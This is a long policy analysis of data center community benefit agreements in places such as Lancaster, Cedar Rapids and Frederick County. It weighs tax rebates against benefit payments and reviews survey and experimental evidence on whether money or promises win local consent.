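In the fall of 2025, Lancaster was writing zoning rules for data centers. The first draft, from October, would have allowed them only by special exception, and only in two zoning districts (City of Lancaster's *Data Center Zoning Ordinance First Draft* (2025)). In the CBA, the city agreed to exempt both campuses from the new rules, but the West campus is exempt only if its owner submits its plans within two years.

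Lancaster was in a weak position to ask for more. In February 2025 its zoning officer had advised the owners that existing rules already allowed data centers on both sites, and demolition permits followed in June. Frank Arcoleo of Lancaster Stands Up, a community group, complained that officials had quietly classified the buildings as warehouses (The Keystone's *Lancaster residents oppose plans for new AI data centers* (2025)). The Federation of American Scientists attributes the agreement's gaps, such as the lack of hiring targets and air monitoring, to this late start. Lancaster Stands Up said it received the text only two days before the council voted. Still, $20 million with no city tax break is a good result, since the owners could probably have built without any agreement.

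### Wording that is hard to enforce

A court can enforce a promise only if it can tell whether the developer has broken it. Columbia Law School found several promises in the Lancaster agreement that fail this test. The owners must "reasonably maximize" the rainwater they capture for irrigation and must include features for climate resilience "where feasible". They must also make "good faith efforts" to hire local people and set percentage goals in a later plan. They don't have to reach those goals, so they could comply by holding job fairs even if they hired nobody from Lancaster.

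The agreement also doesn't say how much power the data centers will use, so readers can't compare the $20 million with the size of the project, as they can for Byron's solar farm, or judge whether the clean energy promise is realistic.

Two of Columbia Law School's other criticisms seem less serious. One is that the noise limit has no decibel number, but measuring background noise before construction will produce one, probably lower than the 55 or 65 decibels in many county codes. The other is that the limit applies to each campus separately, so both could comply while their combined noise exceeds what the agreement intends. That would matter if the same homes could hear both, but the campuses are on the east and west sides of the city.

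St. Louis used even weaker language. Its developer must make "reasonable efforts" to get half of its power from renewable sources within five years, and if it fails, it "must endeavor" to buy local certificates.

### Cedar Rapids, and a net calculation

Cedar Rapids, Iowa, negotiated agreements with Google and with QTS, the Blackstone company that later abandoned the Digital Gateway. According to Brookings' *Why community benefit agreements are necessary for data centers* (2026), QTS will pay $18 million over 18 years, and Google will pay what appears to be $400,000 a year for 15 years, or $6 million in total. In exchange, the city granted a 70% tax exemption for 20 years to projects with at least 31 full-time jobs paying $26.20 an hour or more.

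The agreement with the $18 million fund is the best one for calculating a net figure because *Before Breaking Ground* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) has figures for both sides. The site could generate up to $1 billion in property taxes over 20 years, and the city will return an estimated $529 million of that to the company. This is less than 70% of the total because the agreement has other limits and formulas.

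| Over the life of the agreement | Amount |
|---|---|
| Property tax expected with no rebate | $1,000 million |
| Rebate to the company | −$529 million |
| Payments into the community fund | +$18 million |
| What the public keeps | $489 million |

The city rebates about $29 in tax for every dollar that goes into the fund. The public is $511 million worse off than if the city taxed the data center in full. If the site produced only half the expected tax, the rebate would still be about 15 times the size of the fund. The table leaves out another rebate, 75% of a fee the city receives from the electricity provider.

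Whether Cedar Rapids got a good deal depends on what the company would have done without the rebate. If it would have built somewhere else, the public gains the $489 million, minus the cost of serving the site. If it would have built in Cedar Rapids anyway, the city gave up $511 million and got nothing in return. On these figures, refusing the rebate would have been the better choice if the chance of the company coming anyway was more than about 49%. Cities rarely know that chance, and the company has an incentive to understate it.

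The Federation suggests that the fund in such a deal should at least equal the tax the city gives up. By that standard, the Cedar Rapids fund is about 3% of the size it should be. The jobs don't make up the difference either. If the 31-job threshold applies to this project, the rebate comes to about $17 million per required job.

### Ten agreements compared

Few cities publish these contracts, partly because of nondisclosure agreements. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have stopped requiring nondisclosure agreements, according to *Facing pushback on data centers, tech giants are promising hosts more money* (Levy and Huamani, 2026). The Federation of American Scientists started from blog posts by Brookings and Columbia, searched local news for mentions of other deals, and filed public records requests for contracts it couldn't find online. It had eight contracts by the summer of 2026 and compared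 ten in its report.

| Place | Payments to the community | Local tax break | Water and noise terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancaster, Pennsylvania | $20 million | None | 20,000 gallons a day per campus; no louder than the background |
| Cedar Rapids, Iowa | $18 million | 70% of property tax for 20 years | None |
| Festus, Missouri | $45 million | 75–100% of tax on equipment for 25 years, less small PILOTs | Water plan to follow; 60 decibels at homes |
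| Warrenton, Missouri | About $79 million | 75% of most tax on equipment for 15–20 years | None |
| St. Louis, Missouri | About $16 million | None | Closed-loop cooling; yearly noise report |
| Frederick County, Maryland | More than $110 million | None | Drinking water limit falls to 300,000 gallons a day; 55 decibels |
| El Paso, Texas | None | 80% of city property tax, up to 35 years in all | Water in a separate agreement |
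| Marysville, Ohio | About $1.2 million a year as a PILOT | 100% of property tax on each building for 15 years | None |
| DeKalb, Illinois | None | Half of the city's electricity tax for 20 years | No decibel limit |
| Pima County, Arizona | At the developer's discretion | None | Air cooling |

Some of these are not final contracts. For Warrenton, the Federation had a cost-benefit analysis of the agreement, and the St. Louis agreement was not yet final. The ten may also not be typical, because they are the ones that reporters or records officers made available. A search like this would probably miss a private agreement with a residents' coalition, since public records laws generally don't cover it.

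Nine of the ten agreements address taxes and eight include financial contributions. Seven cover employment, six water and energy, five noise, three lighting and two electronic waste. All ten require the developer to follow laws that already apply to it. Water and quality of life were the two most common concerns at public hearings in 2026, but four of the agreements don't mention water and half don't mention noise.

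Lancaster, St. Louis, Frederick County and Pima County granted no local tax break, and their contracts all include concrete terms on water. Of the six places that did grant one, only Festus and El Paso mention water in their contracts, and both leave the details to other documents. Ten contracts are too few to prove that tax breaks lead to weaker water terms, and some cities may cover water in their ordinary utility rules. But a city that is competing for a data center with tax breaks is probably in a poor position to ask for limits as well.

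Frederick County has the largest package, a national record according to Tom's Hardware's *Maryland data center developers offer residents biggest-ever US community benefits package*. It includes money for a school, parks and a fire engine, and the county can move the money between projects without asking the developer. The developer also agreed to a noise limit of 55 decibels where the zoning allows 70, which sounds roughly a third as loud. In return, the county froze its zoning rules for the project. If a later board passes a law that restricts the site, the county is in breach.

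The Festus agreement covers the data center over which four council members lost their seats. It includes an offer to buy homes within 1,000 feet of the site from owners who want to leave. The payments depend on the developer getting its tax abatement. Warrenton will issue $85 billion in bonds, about $10 million for each of its 8,429 residents. Bonds like these are mostly a legal device for exempting equipment from property tax. The city takes title to the equipment and leases it back, and residents normally don't owe the debt.

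Pima County's agreement on Project Blue is one of the weakest. It lists specific sums for the community, but these are projections, and the developer can spend the money as it chooses. The county can't ask a court to order the developer to keep its promises, and a dispute over the renewable energy commitment ends in nonbinding mediation.

The Federation concluded that none of the ten agreements contained binding requirements on employment, but its own summaries describe penalties for missing job targets in at least three. El Paso can reduce its tax rebate if the developer employs fewer than 50 people, Warrenton's developer owes larger PILOTs if it misses its target of 35 jobs per phase, and St. Louis can collect damages for a shortfall in hiring. The numbers of jobs are small, and none of the agreements guarantees that a certain share will go to local residents.

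The St. Louis agreement has an unusual clause that requires the developer to pay the city if tax revenue falls short. The city expects $432 million from the data center over ten years, and the developer pays $15,000 for every $100,000 below that amount. If revenue came in $100 million short, the city would receive $15 million.

The agreements often lack what residents might want most. A committee in Lysander, New York, suggested that a developer set aside 20% of the value of nearby homes to compensate owners whose property loses value, and create a separate fund for wells that go bad (Town of Lysander (2026)). The Festus buyout comes closest to the first idea, and none of the ten agreements seems to include the second. Few require regular public reports on water use. In The Dalles, Oregon, officials said that revenue from data centers had held a 2025 water rate increase to 7% instead of 35%,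 but the city redacted the water amounts in the agreements as trade secrets. Hochard and Bogus (2026) think the secrecy fed suspicion of a deal that made economic sense.

Nobody knows yet how well these contracts work. Several officials and advocates told the Federation that they had never heard of a data center closing, so clauses about cleaning up an abandoned site are untested. Most of the agreements are also so new that the buildings they cover haven't opened.

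### Can the benefits make up for the tax breaks?

Greg LeRoy directs Good Jobs First, which tracks company subsidies and helped publish the first manual on CBAs. He worries that data center developers will use the agreements to make bad deals look good, as some stadium developers have done with free tickets and T-shirts. His main objection in *‘Community Benefits’ from a Hyperscale Data Center are a Mighty Tall Order* (LeRoy, 2026) is about taxes. States lose between 52 and 91 cents of every dollar they give data centers in tax breaks, mostly because they don't charge sales tax on building materials and equipment. Georgia is losing $2.5 billion this year, Virginia $1.9 billion and Texas $1 billion.

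LeRoy puts the price of a hyperscale campus at $5 billion or more and sales tax at 6% to 8%, so a sales tax exemption for one campus could be worth $300 million to $400 million. The actual value would be lower at first, because part of the price is labor and land, but it would grow each time the company replaced its chips. Even the Frederick County package would cover only about a third of the exemption.

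Ordinary taxes also tend to be worth much more than a CBA. In St. Louis, the developer's $16 million payment is less than 4% of the tax revenue the city expects in the first ten years. Officials in Joliet, Illinois, expect a data center there to pay about $310 million in property taxes over 30 years, plus $40 million in utility taxes, according to Third Way's *No Free Ride*. A city could easily do better by collecting its normal taxes without a CBA than by signing a generous CBA and giving up most of the tax.

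LeRoy wants states to repeal the exemptions and require 90 days' notice and three public hearings for each project before communities discuss local benefits such as apprenticeships and hiring. But a town can't repeal a state's sales tax exemption. If it refuses to sign a CBA, the state still loses the same tax revenue and the town gets nothing. LeRoy's argument is therefore stronger against local tax breaks than against the agreements themselves, although officials can use a well-publicized fund to distract from a much larger rebate, as the figures from Cedar Rapids suggest.

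Brookings and the World Resources Institute both favor CBAs. Brookings, a Washington think tank, argues that they should be public contracts that put numbers on jobs, tax revenue and electricity costs, so residents can see what a project will bring and hold the company to it. It would let cities grant tax breaks tied to the jobs a company creates, and would charge a fee if a data center closes early. It also warns against exemptions that outlast the data center. Cedar Rapids ties its rebate to jobs, as Brookings recommends, but the condition does almost nothing to reduce the rebate's cost because a billion-dollar project can easily meet the threshold of 31 jobs.

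The World Resources Institute makes a more modest case, arguing that zoning and noise laws should come first and that an agreement can add what a general law can't, such as limits suited to one site. Where local rules are weak, the agreement may be the only protection residents have. The institute acknowledges that some communities wouldn't welcome a large data center under any agreement. Its recommendations address several weaknesses in Lancaster's agreement. The parent company should sign along with the company that owns the site, the agreement should set fines for each day a data center exceeds its noise or water limit, and an independent group should check compliance.

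The timing of negotiations makes most of these ideas harder to achieve. Local officials often have to settle power, permits and tax incentives in a hurry, and add community benefits at the end as a sweetener, according to Brookings' *Turning the data center boom into long-term local prosperity*. By then the tax break, usually the most valuable item for both sides, can no longer be negotiated. The Federation recommends that governments grant no exemption without a chance to renegotiate it after five years, since nobody can predict what a data center will be worth in 2046.

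## Can money and promises win consent?

In June 2026, researchers at the University of Virginia surveyed more than 3,200 American adults, of whom 2,642 either opposed a data center in their local area or had no opinion. The researchers asked this group to imagine that a technology company was negotiating with their local government over a one-time tax rebate for all residents, and asked how large a rebate would make them willing to say they supported the project. The median answer was $10,000, the National Security Institute reported, and 22% wanted more than $1 million.

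The institute estimated that paying $10,000 to everyone in a median-sized county would cost $240 million, which implies a county of about 24,000 people. The total is small compared with the price of a large campus.

| Project | Cost | $240 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Hyperion, Louisiana | over $50 billion | under 0.5% |
| Oracle's Project Jupiter, New Mexico | about $21 billion | 1.1% |
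| Saline Township, Michigan | $16 billion | 1.5% |
| A 100 MW data center at Saline Township's prices | $1–1.6 billion | 15–24% |

A year's delay at Jupiter after the money is spent would cost about $1.5 billion in interest and rent, six times the $240 million rebate. If paying the rebate would reliably prevent such a delay, a company should pay it.

The total depends heavily on who counts as a local resident. Jupiter's county has about 220,000 people, so the same rebate there would cost $2.2 billion, a tenth of the project. In Saline Township, which has 2,277 people, it would cost $23 million, compared with the $14 million in the township's settlement. Warrenton, Missouri, a city of 8,429, negotiated about $79 million, or roughly $9,400 per resident. Some developers are therefore already paying close to the median price, but they pay it to governments over many years, and the one in Warrenton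 also gets a large tax break.

### What the median leaves out

It isn't clear whether the $10,000 median includes people who wanted more than $1 million or would not accept any sum. The institute left both groups out of one of its charts. The institute also wrote that most non-supporters would accept "a few thousand dollars", which can't be true if the same group's median is $10,000.

The difference affects how many people the money would win over. About 82% of the sample were non-supporters and 18% were supporters. If the median covers every non-supporter, a $10,000 rebate would bring support to about 59%. If it leaves out the 22% of non-supporters with the highest prices, only 39% of all non-supporters would accept $10,000, and support would reach about 50%.

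An unsigned working analysis, *Data Center Public Sentiment*, seems to cover an early batch of the same survey, with 2,523 responses. The price question was optional, but very few people skipped it. One person who strongly opposed a data center asked for minus $1, and another entered a 1 followed by 308 zeros. Answers like these are refusals written as prices, and the result depends heavily on how an analyst treats them. The analysis counts supporters as wanting $0.

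| Who is included | Median price |
|---|---|
| Everyone who answered | $5,000 |
| Without the 141 people who named more than $1 billion | $2,500 |
| Without the 323 people who named more than $1 million | $1,000 |

Refusals can also lower the median. Before surveying people, the researchers had the AI model Claude simulate 300 answers, and its output included a warning that people whom no amount would sway might enter $0. The survey would then count them as the cheapest opponents to win over.

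Paying residents the median amount would leave 40% to 50% of them unpersuaded, whichever way the median was calculated. The 22% who wanted more than $1 million make up about 18% of all adults, about the same share as supported a data center without payment. In a county of 24,000, that would be more than 4,000 people, and a few dozen are enough to fill a hearing or start a lawsuit. The median also rose with household income, from $10,000 for people below $75,000 to $25,000 for those between $75,000 and $150,000 and $50,000 for those above that. A flat rebate would therefore win over a smaller share of the residents who can best afford a lawyer.

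Answers to a hypothetical offer are weak evidence of how people would respond to a real one, and could overstate or understate the payment needed to win their support. Respondents lose nothing by naming a high price, and those who see it as an opening bid have reason to ask for more than they would accept. But the question was about being willing to *say* they supported the project, which is easier than living with the noise for 30 years. A real offer would also come from a particular company and concern a particular field, and neighbors would talk about it.

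It takes much less money to lose support than to win it. In POLITICO's January poll, a $10 increase in the monthly bill halved support among people open to a local data center. That increase would take 83 years to add up to $10,000. The two polls used different questions and samples, but together they suggest that a small increase in bills can undo the effect of a large payment.

### Which investments people prefer

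The Virginia researchers also ran an experiment on where people want a company's money to go. They randomly assigned people to one of four conditions and measured their views before and after, so that a larger change in one group could be attributed to the kind of investment rather than to differences between the people in each group. The UVA National Security Institute's October overview describes this design but gives no effect sizes, so it doesn't show whether a school, a water system or a tax cut changes views most, or whether any of them changes views much.

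In a German experiment, Heering and Voeten varied the project instead of the payment. *How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support* used a conjoint design, in which people choose between projects that differ in several features at once. This makes them weigh one feature against another, which most American polls on the subject don't do. As the title indicates, support depended on national control of the data center and its effects on emissions and energy prices.

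### Arguments, clean power and safety rules

Several American groups have tested whether an argument or a promise would change voters' minds. Each group has an interest in the approach it tested, and each found that it worked.

| Group | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rainey Center, which advises on how to win voters over | Being told that data centers reuse their cooling water | 37% more supportive, 6% less |
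| Climate Power, which campaigns for clean energy | Wind or solar power instead of coal or gas | Net support of +25 instead of −16 |
| America Is All In, a climate coalition | A local data center run on clean energy | Net support of +31 instead of −9 |
| AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group for AI regulation | Safety rules for AI attached to the project | Opposition of 38% instead of 57% |

The first row comes from the Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026), a May poll of 1,010 registered voters that names no funder. The poll also tested eight arguments in favor of data centers. The strongest, with a net gain of 37 points, was the claim that people have spread many lies and that new data centers bring their own power and recycle water. Lower property taxes scored +36, blue-collar construction jobs +35, and competition with China +30. A warning that the Chinese government could access people's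 family photos scored lowest, at +24.

Rainey's respondents judged whether a statement had changed their view right after reading it, without hearing opposing arguments. People are bad at judging this, and someone who already supported data centers can truthfully answer that an argument made them more supportive. The net gain from the water message was 20 points in Rainey Center's March poll and 31 in May, and the group concluded that education was getting more powerful. But over roughly the same months, opposition in Heatmap Pro's polls rose from 51% to 71%, which is another reason not to take Rainey's results literally.

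The best-scoring argument, that new data centers generate their own power and reuse their water, is only partly true. Some do, but many draw from the grid, and a site with evaporative cooling can use millions of gallons of water a day. A developer who wins a town's support with a general claim about data centers may lose it when the permit application shows how much power and water the proposed site will use.

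Clean energy also produced large changes in support. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), done for Climate Power, collected 5,428 responses around the start of February. It found that 53% would support a data center near their community if it ran mainly on wind or solar power, and 31% would if it ran on coal or gas. But when an earlier question asked about building data centers close to where people live, including near their own community, only 16% were in favor, about half the support for the coal or gas version. Some of the difference between 16% and 53% must therefore come from how the questions were worded, since few people are likely to support a data center because it runs on coal or gas.

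Global Strategy Group's *Americans hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026) gives more detail on the April poll in the third row. New wind and solar power had net support of 39 points, compared with −21 for new coal plants and −18 for gas or diesel generators beside the data center. With clean energy, the share who thought a local data center would have a good effect or none on their utility bills rose from 35% to 53%. In rural counties that had already fought over a data center, where developers would most need the promise of clean power to work, a majority supported a data center with clean power, but support was lower than elsewhere.

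In Virginia, 52% of voters said they would be more likely to support a nearby data center if it ran entirely on renewable energy and had no diesel generators, according to *Virginia residents sour on data centers, according to several recent polls*, a memo from the environmental campaign group Stand.earth. Few real projects would meet that description. Diesel backup is standard, Lancaster's agreement lets the owner buy certificates from anywhere in the country, and Meta is paying for gas plants at Hyperion.

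The safety rules in the last row mostly concern AI, not the building. In the AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached*, a June poll of 1,007 likely voters, 21% said they would allow a local data center with no AI-specific rules, and a majority said they would allow one with them. That fits the idea that some of the opposition is about AI. But no county board can regulate AI models, so a developer could not easily make this offer at a hearing.

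Because three such different promises all improve voters' views this much, their shared features may matter more than their specific terms. Each describes a better data center than the one people had in mind and presents its delivery as certain. In practice, much of the problem is that voters doubt companies will deliver. Rainey found that 61% of voters wanted Congress to turn the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge into law, while 15% thought a voluntary pledge was enough. Only 9% had heard that companies had signed it.

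### When an offer of money lowers support

Economists have known for decades that paying people to accept an unwanted building can backfire. The best-known evidence comes from *The Cost of Price Incentives* (Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, 1997), which reports a survey of people living where the Swiss government was considering a store for nuclear waste. Of those surveyed, 50.8% said they would accept it, but only 24.6% agreed when interviewers added that parliament would pay every resident between about $2,000 and $6,500 a year. The interviewers then raised the offer for those who had refused, and just one person changed their mind.

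Frey and Oberholzer-Gee think many of the Swiss had agreed out of civic duty, because the country had to put the waste somewhere. The offer of money made people see the decision as a transaction, which they could refuse because the price was too low or because they didn't want to accept money for it. Economists call this crowding out. A generous offer could also have made people think the danger was greater than they had been told, but the study found that few respondents made that connection.

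The Virginia survey could not have detected this effect. In Switzerland, money put off people who had already agreed without it, but the Virginia researchers asked the price question only of people who did not support a data center. An offer that persuaded half of them might still have put off some of the 18% who were in favor.

Still, the effect is probably smaller for data centers, because offering people money doesn't turn a project into a business deal if they already see it as one. Half of the Swiss respondents were willing to take the waste without payment, so there was a lot of goodwill to lose. Few Americans seem to think of accepting a data center as a duty. When Rainey's respondents ranked seven priorities for data center policy, beating China at AI came last, and 48% put local worries about electricity and water first even if more data centers went overseas.

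Wind farms are a closer match, because developers have been paying their neighbors for years. Jørgensen, Anker and Lassen (2020), in *Distributive fairness and local acceptance of wind turbines*, studied Danish projects and found that the country's compensation schemes did little for local acceptance, partly because some residents saw the payments as bribes. Walker, Russel and Kurz (2017), in *Community Benefits or Community Bribes?*, used a postal survey experiment to test how the idea of bribery affects support. Among people who had read the suggestion that such payments are bribes, support for a wind farm was less likely when the developer chose to pay than when public policy required it.

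That result favors rules over benefits negotiated case by case. Detroit's ordinance sets out when developers must negotiate benefits, so a payment made under it could look less like a bribe than one that simply arrives a week before the vote. American voters seem to agree, since 66% in Rainey's poll wanted to require community benefit agreements before construction begins. But a requirement is easy to support when someone else has to meet it, and the question didn't mention that an agreement usually commits the community to stop fighting the project.

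### Timing, process and who is paying

If a company offers money before it has chosen a site, residents can treat the offer as one of the project's terms and reject both. Most data center offers come later, after the company has optioned land, signed nondisclosure agreements and talked with the utility. By then, the same sum looks like compensation for a decision that other people have already made.

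People also care about how a decision was made, separately from what they get out of it. Firestone, Hoen and colleagues (2018), in *Reconsidering barriers to wind power projects*, surveyed people living near American wind turbines. Those who thought the planning process had been fair had a better opinion of the project, and they were more likely to think the process fair if the developer had been open with them and the community could influence the outcome. The correlation may partly run the other way, because people who like the result tend to forgive the process. But speakers at the data center hearings of 2026 also complained about the process, raising lack of transparency about as often as water. In Rainey's poll, 48% of voters thought the community should have the main say, through a public vote. Giving money to a county's general budget doesn't address these complaints about the process.

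Whether people trust the company making the promise may also matter. Blue Rose Research's *America Is All In AI Data Centers Research* (2026) includes a December 2025 survey of 4,655 people about their views of individual companies.

| Company | Favorable | Unfavorable | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 78% | 19% | about +58 |
| Amazon | 76% | 21% | about +56 |
| Facebook | 62% | 35% | +27 |
| Anthropic | 8% | 13% | −5 |
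| OpenAI | 29% | 36% | −7 |
| xAI | 11% | 33% | −22 |

A town might therefore listen to Google more readily than to xAI, and to either more readily than to an unknown developer. But people who like a company's search engine may not trust it with their water supply. When Global Strategy Group asked whom people trusted to look out for them when data centers are built, technology companies scored −18 and AI companies −27, while local elected officials scored +11 and clean energy companies +18. The distrust extends to data center developers, and Cole links it to the lack of visible local benefits. People may be more willing to believe a company's next promise if it has already paid for something they can see.

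Communities that other industries have let down may be the hardest to persuade. Maia Woluchem and Ana Carolina de Assis Nunes of Data & Society, a research institute, did a year and a half of fieldwork in Pennsylvania, where data center promoters appeal to the state's industrial past. In *Pennsylvania is a Swing-State Case Study for Data Center Politics* (Hendrix, 2026), they discuss why so many communities there don't believe the promises.

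Loudoun County, Virginia, is the closest thing to a long-running test of whether money buys consent. The county expects $1.3 billion in tax revenue from data centers this year, according to *Virginia pushes back on data centers* (Sowers, 2026). That is nearly $3,000 for each of its roughly 440,000 residents. At that rate, the county collects the median price per person from the Virginia survey about every three and a half years. Yet Loudoun ended by-right approval in 2025, and *Data center backlash heats up* (Sowers, 2026) reported that public backlash was still prompting legislation there in September 2026.

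One reason may be that people don't notice the money. The revenue has helped the county cut its property tax rate by 30% over a decade. Yet 51% of Loudoun voters in the April Washington Post–Schar School poll thought data centers were making their tax bills worse, according to a summary by Development Docket (2026). Only about one in twenty Virginians lives in Loudoun, so unless the pollsters interviewed extra people there, that figure rests on fewer than 60 voters. Rising home values may have pushed up bills even as the rate fell. Opponents have a better argument about the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, because the state gives up more through it than the county collects from them. Across Virginia, 67% of voters wanted to end the exemption and 26% wanted to keep it, The Spokesman-Review reported.

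To make the money visible, the administrator of Mecklenburg County, in southern Virginia, presented $1.5 million of tax cuts in the latest budget as a "Data Center Dividend", worth almost $100 to the average taxpaying household outside the towns. A dividend is easier to notice than a lower tax rate, but at $100 a year a household would take 100 years to receive $10,000.

### What happened where communities signed

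President Trump has claimed that a financial deal makes unpopular data centers popular, but the places with signed contracts don't bear that out.

| Place | Contract | The project since then | The opposition since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saline Township, Michigan | Court settlement, October 2025 | Under construction | A neighbor sued to reopen the settlement and lost |
| Lancaster, Pennsylvania | Community benefit agreement, November 2025 | First building due in summer 2027 | A zoning appeal over the second building is on hold |
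| Pima County, Arizona | Development agreement, December 2025 | Site work by April 2026 | Organized opponents spoke against the agreement itself |
| Festus, Missouri | Development agreement, by April 2026 | Council authorized water engineering work in September | Four council members lost their seats, and residents sought recalls |

All four projects are going ahead, while about half of the projects that met a local backlash in 2026 were canceled. This difference doesn't show that the contracts worked, because officials sign with a developer when they expect the project to be built, and projects that collapse early never get as far as signing. Lancaster's owners could probably have built without an agreement, and Saline Township signed because it couldn't afford to keep fighting.

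Opposition didn't obviously fall in any of the four. It grew in Festus, even though the developer had offered $45 million and a buyout for the nearest homeowners. Pima County's supervisors approved the land sale 3–2 in June 2025 and the binding commitments 3–2 in December, so the added promises did not widen the majority. But developers offer the most where resistance is strongest, which would make agreements look useless even if they helped. No pollster seems to have surveyed any of these places both before and after it signed, so a change of mind among people who never go to meetings would have gone unnoticed.

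Few of the agreements are old enough to show whether companies keep their word. Most of the money falls due when construction loans close or buildings open, and limits on noise and water don't take effect until the machines are running. Oracle's payments in New Mexico are further along than most. By its own account, it had paid most of what it promised for local water infrastructure by July 2026, the same month the state refused the project's gas pipeline. The state office that refused the pipeline answers to different voters from the local government that received the money, and Oracle's payments gave those voters little reason to support the pipeline.

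A fair comparison would need contested projects that were alike at the start, some with an agreement and some without. A state that began requiring agreements above a certain project size would come close to providing one, because projects just above and just below the threshold should otherwise be similar. The earliest evidence will come from individual sites. Lancaster's first building should be finished in the summer of 2027, and another payment is due when it opens. The noise test can't happen until the whole campus is complete, which depends on the zoning appeal.
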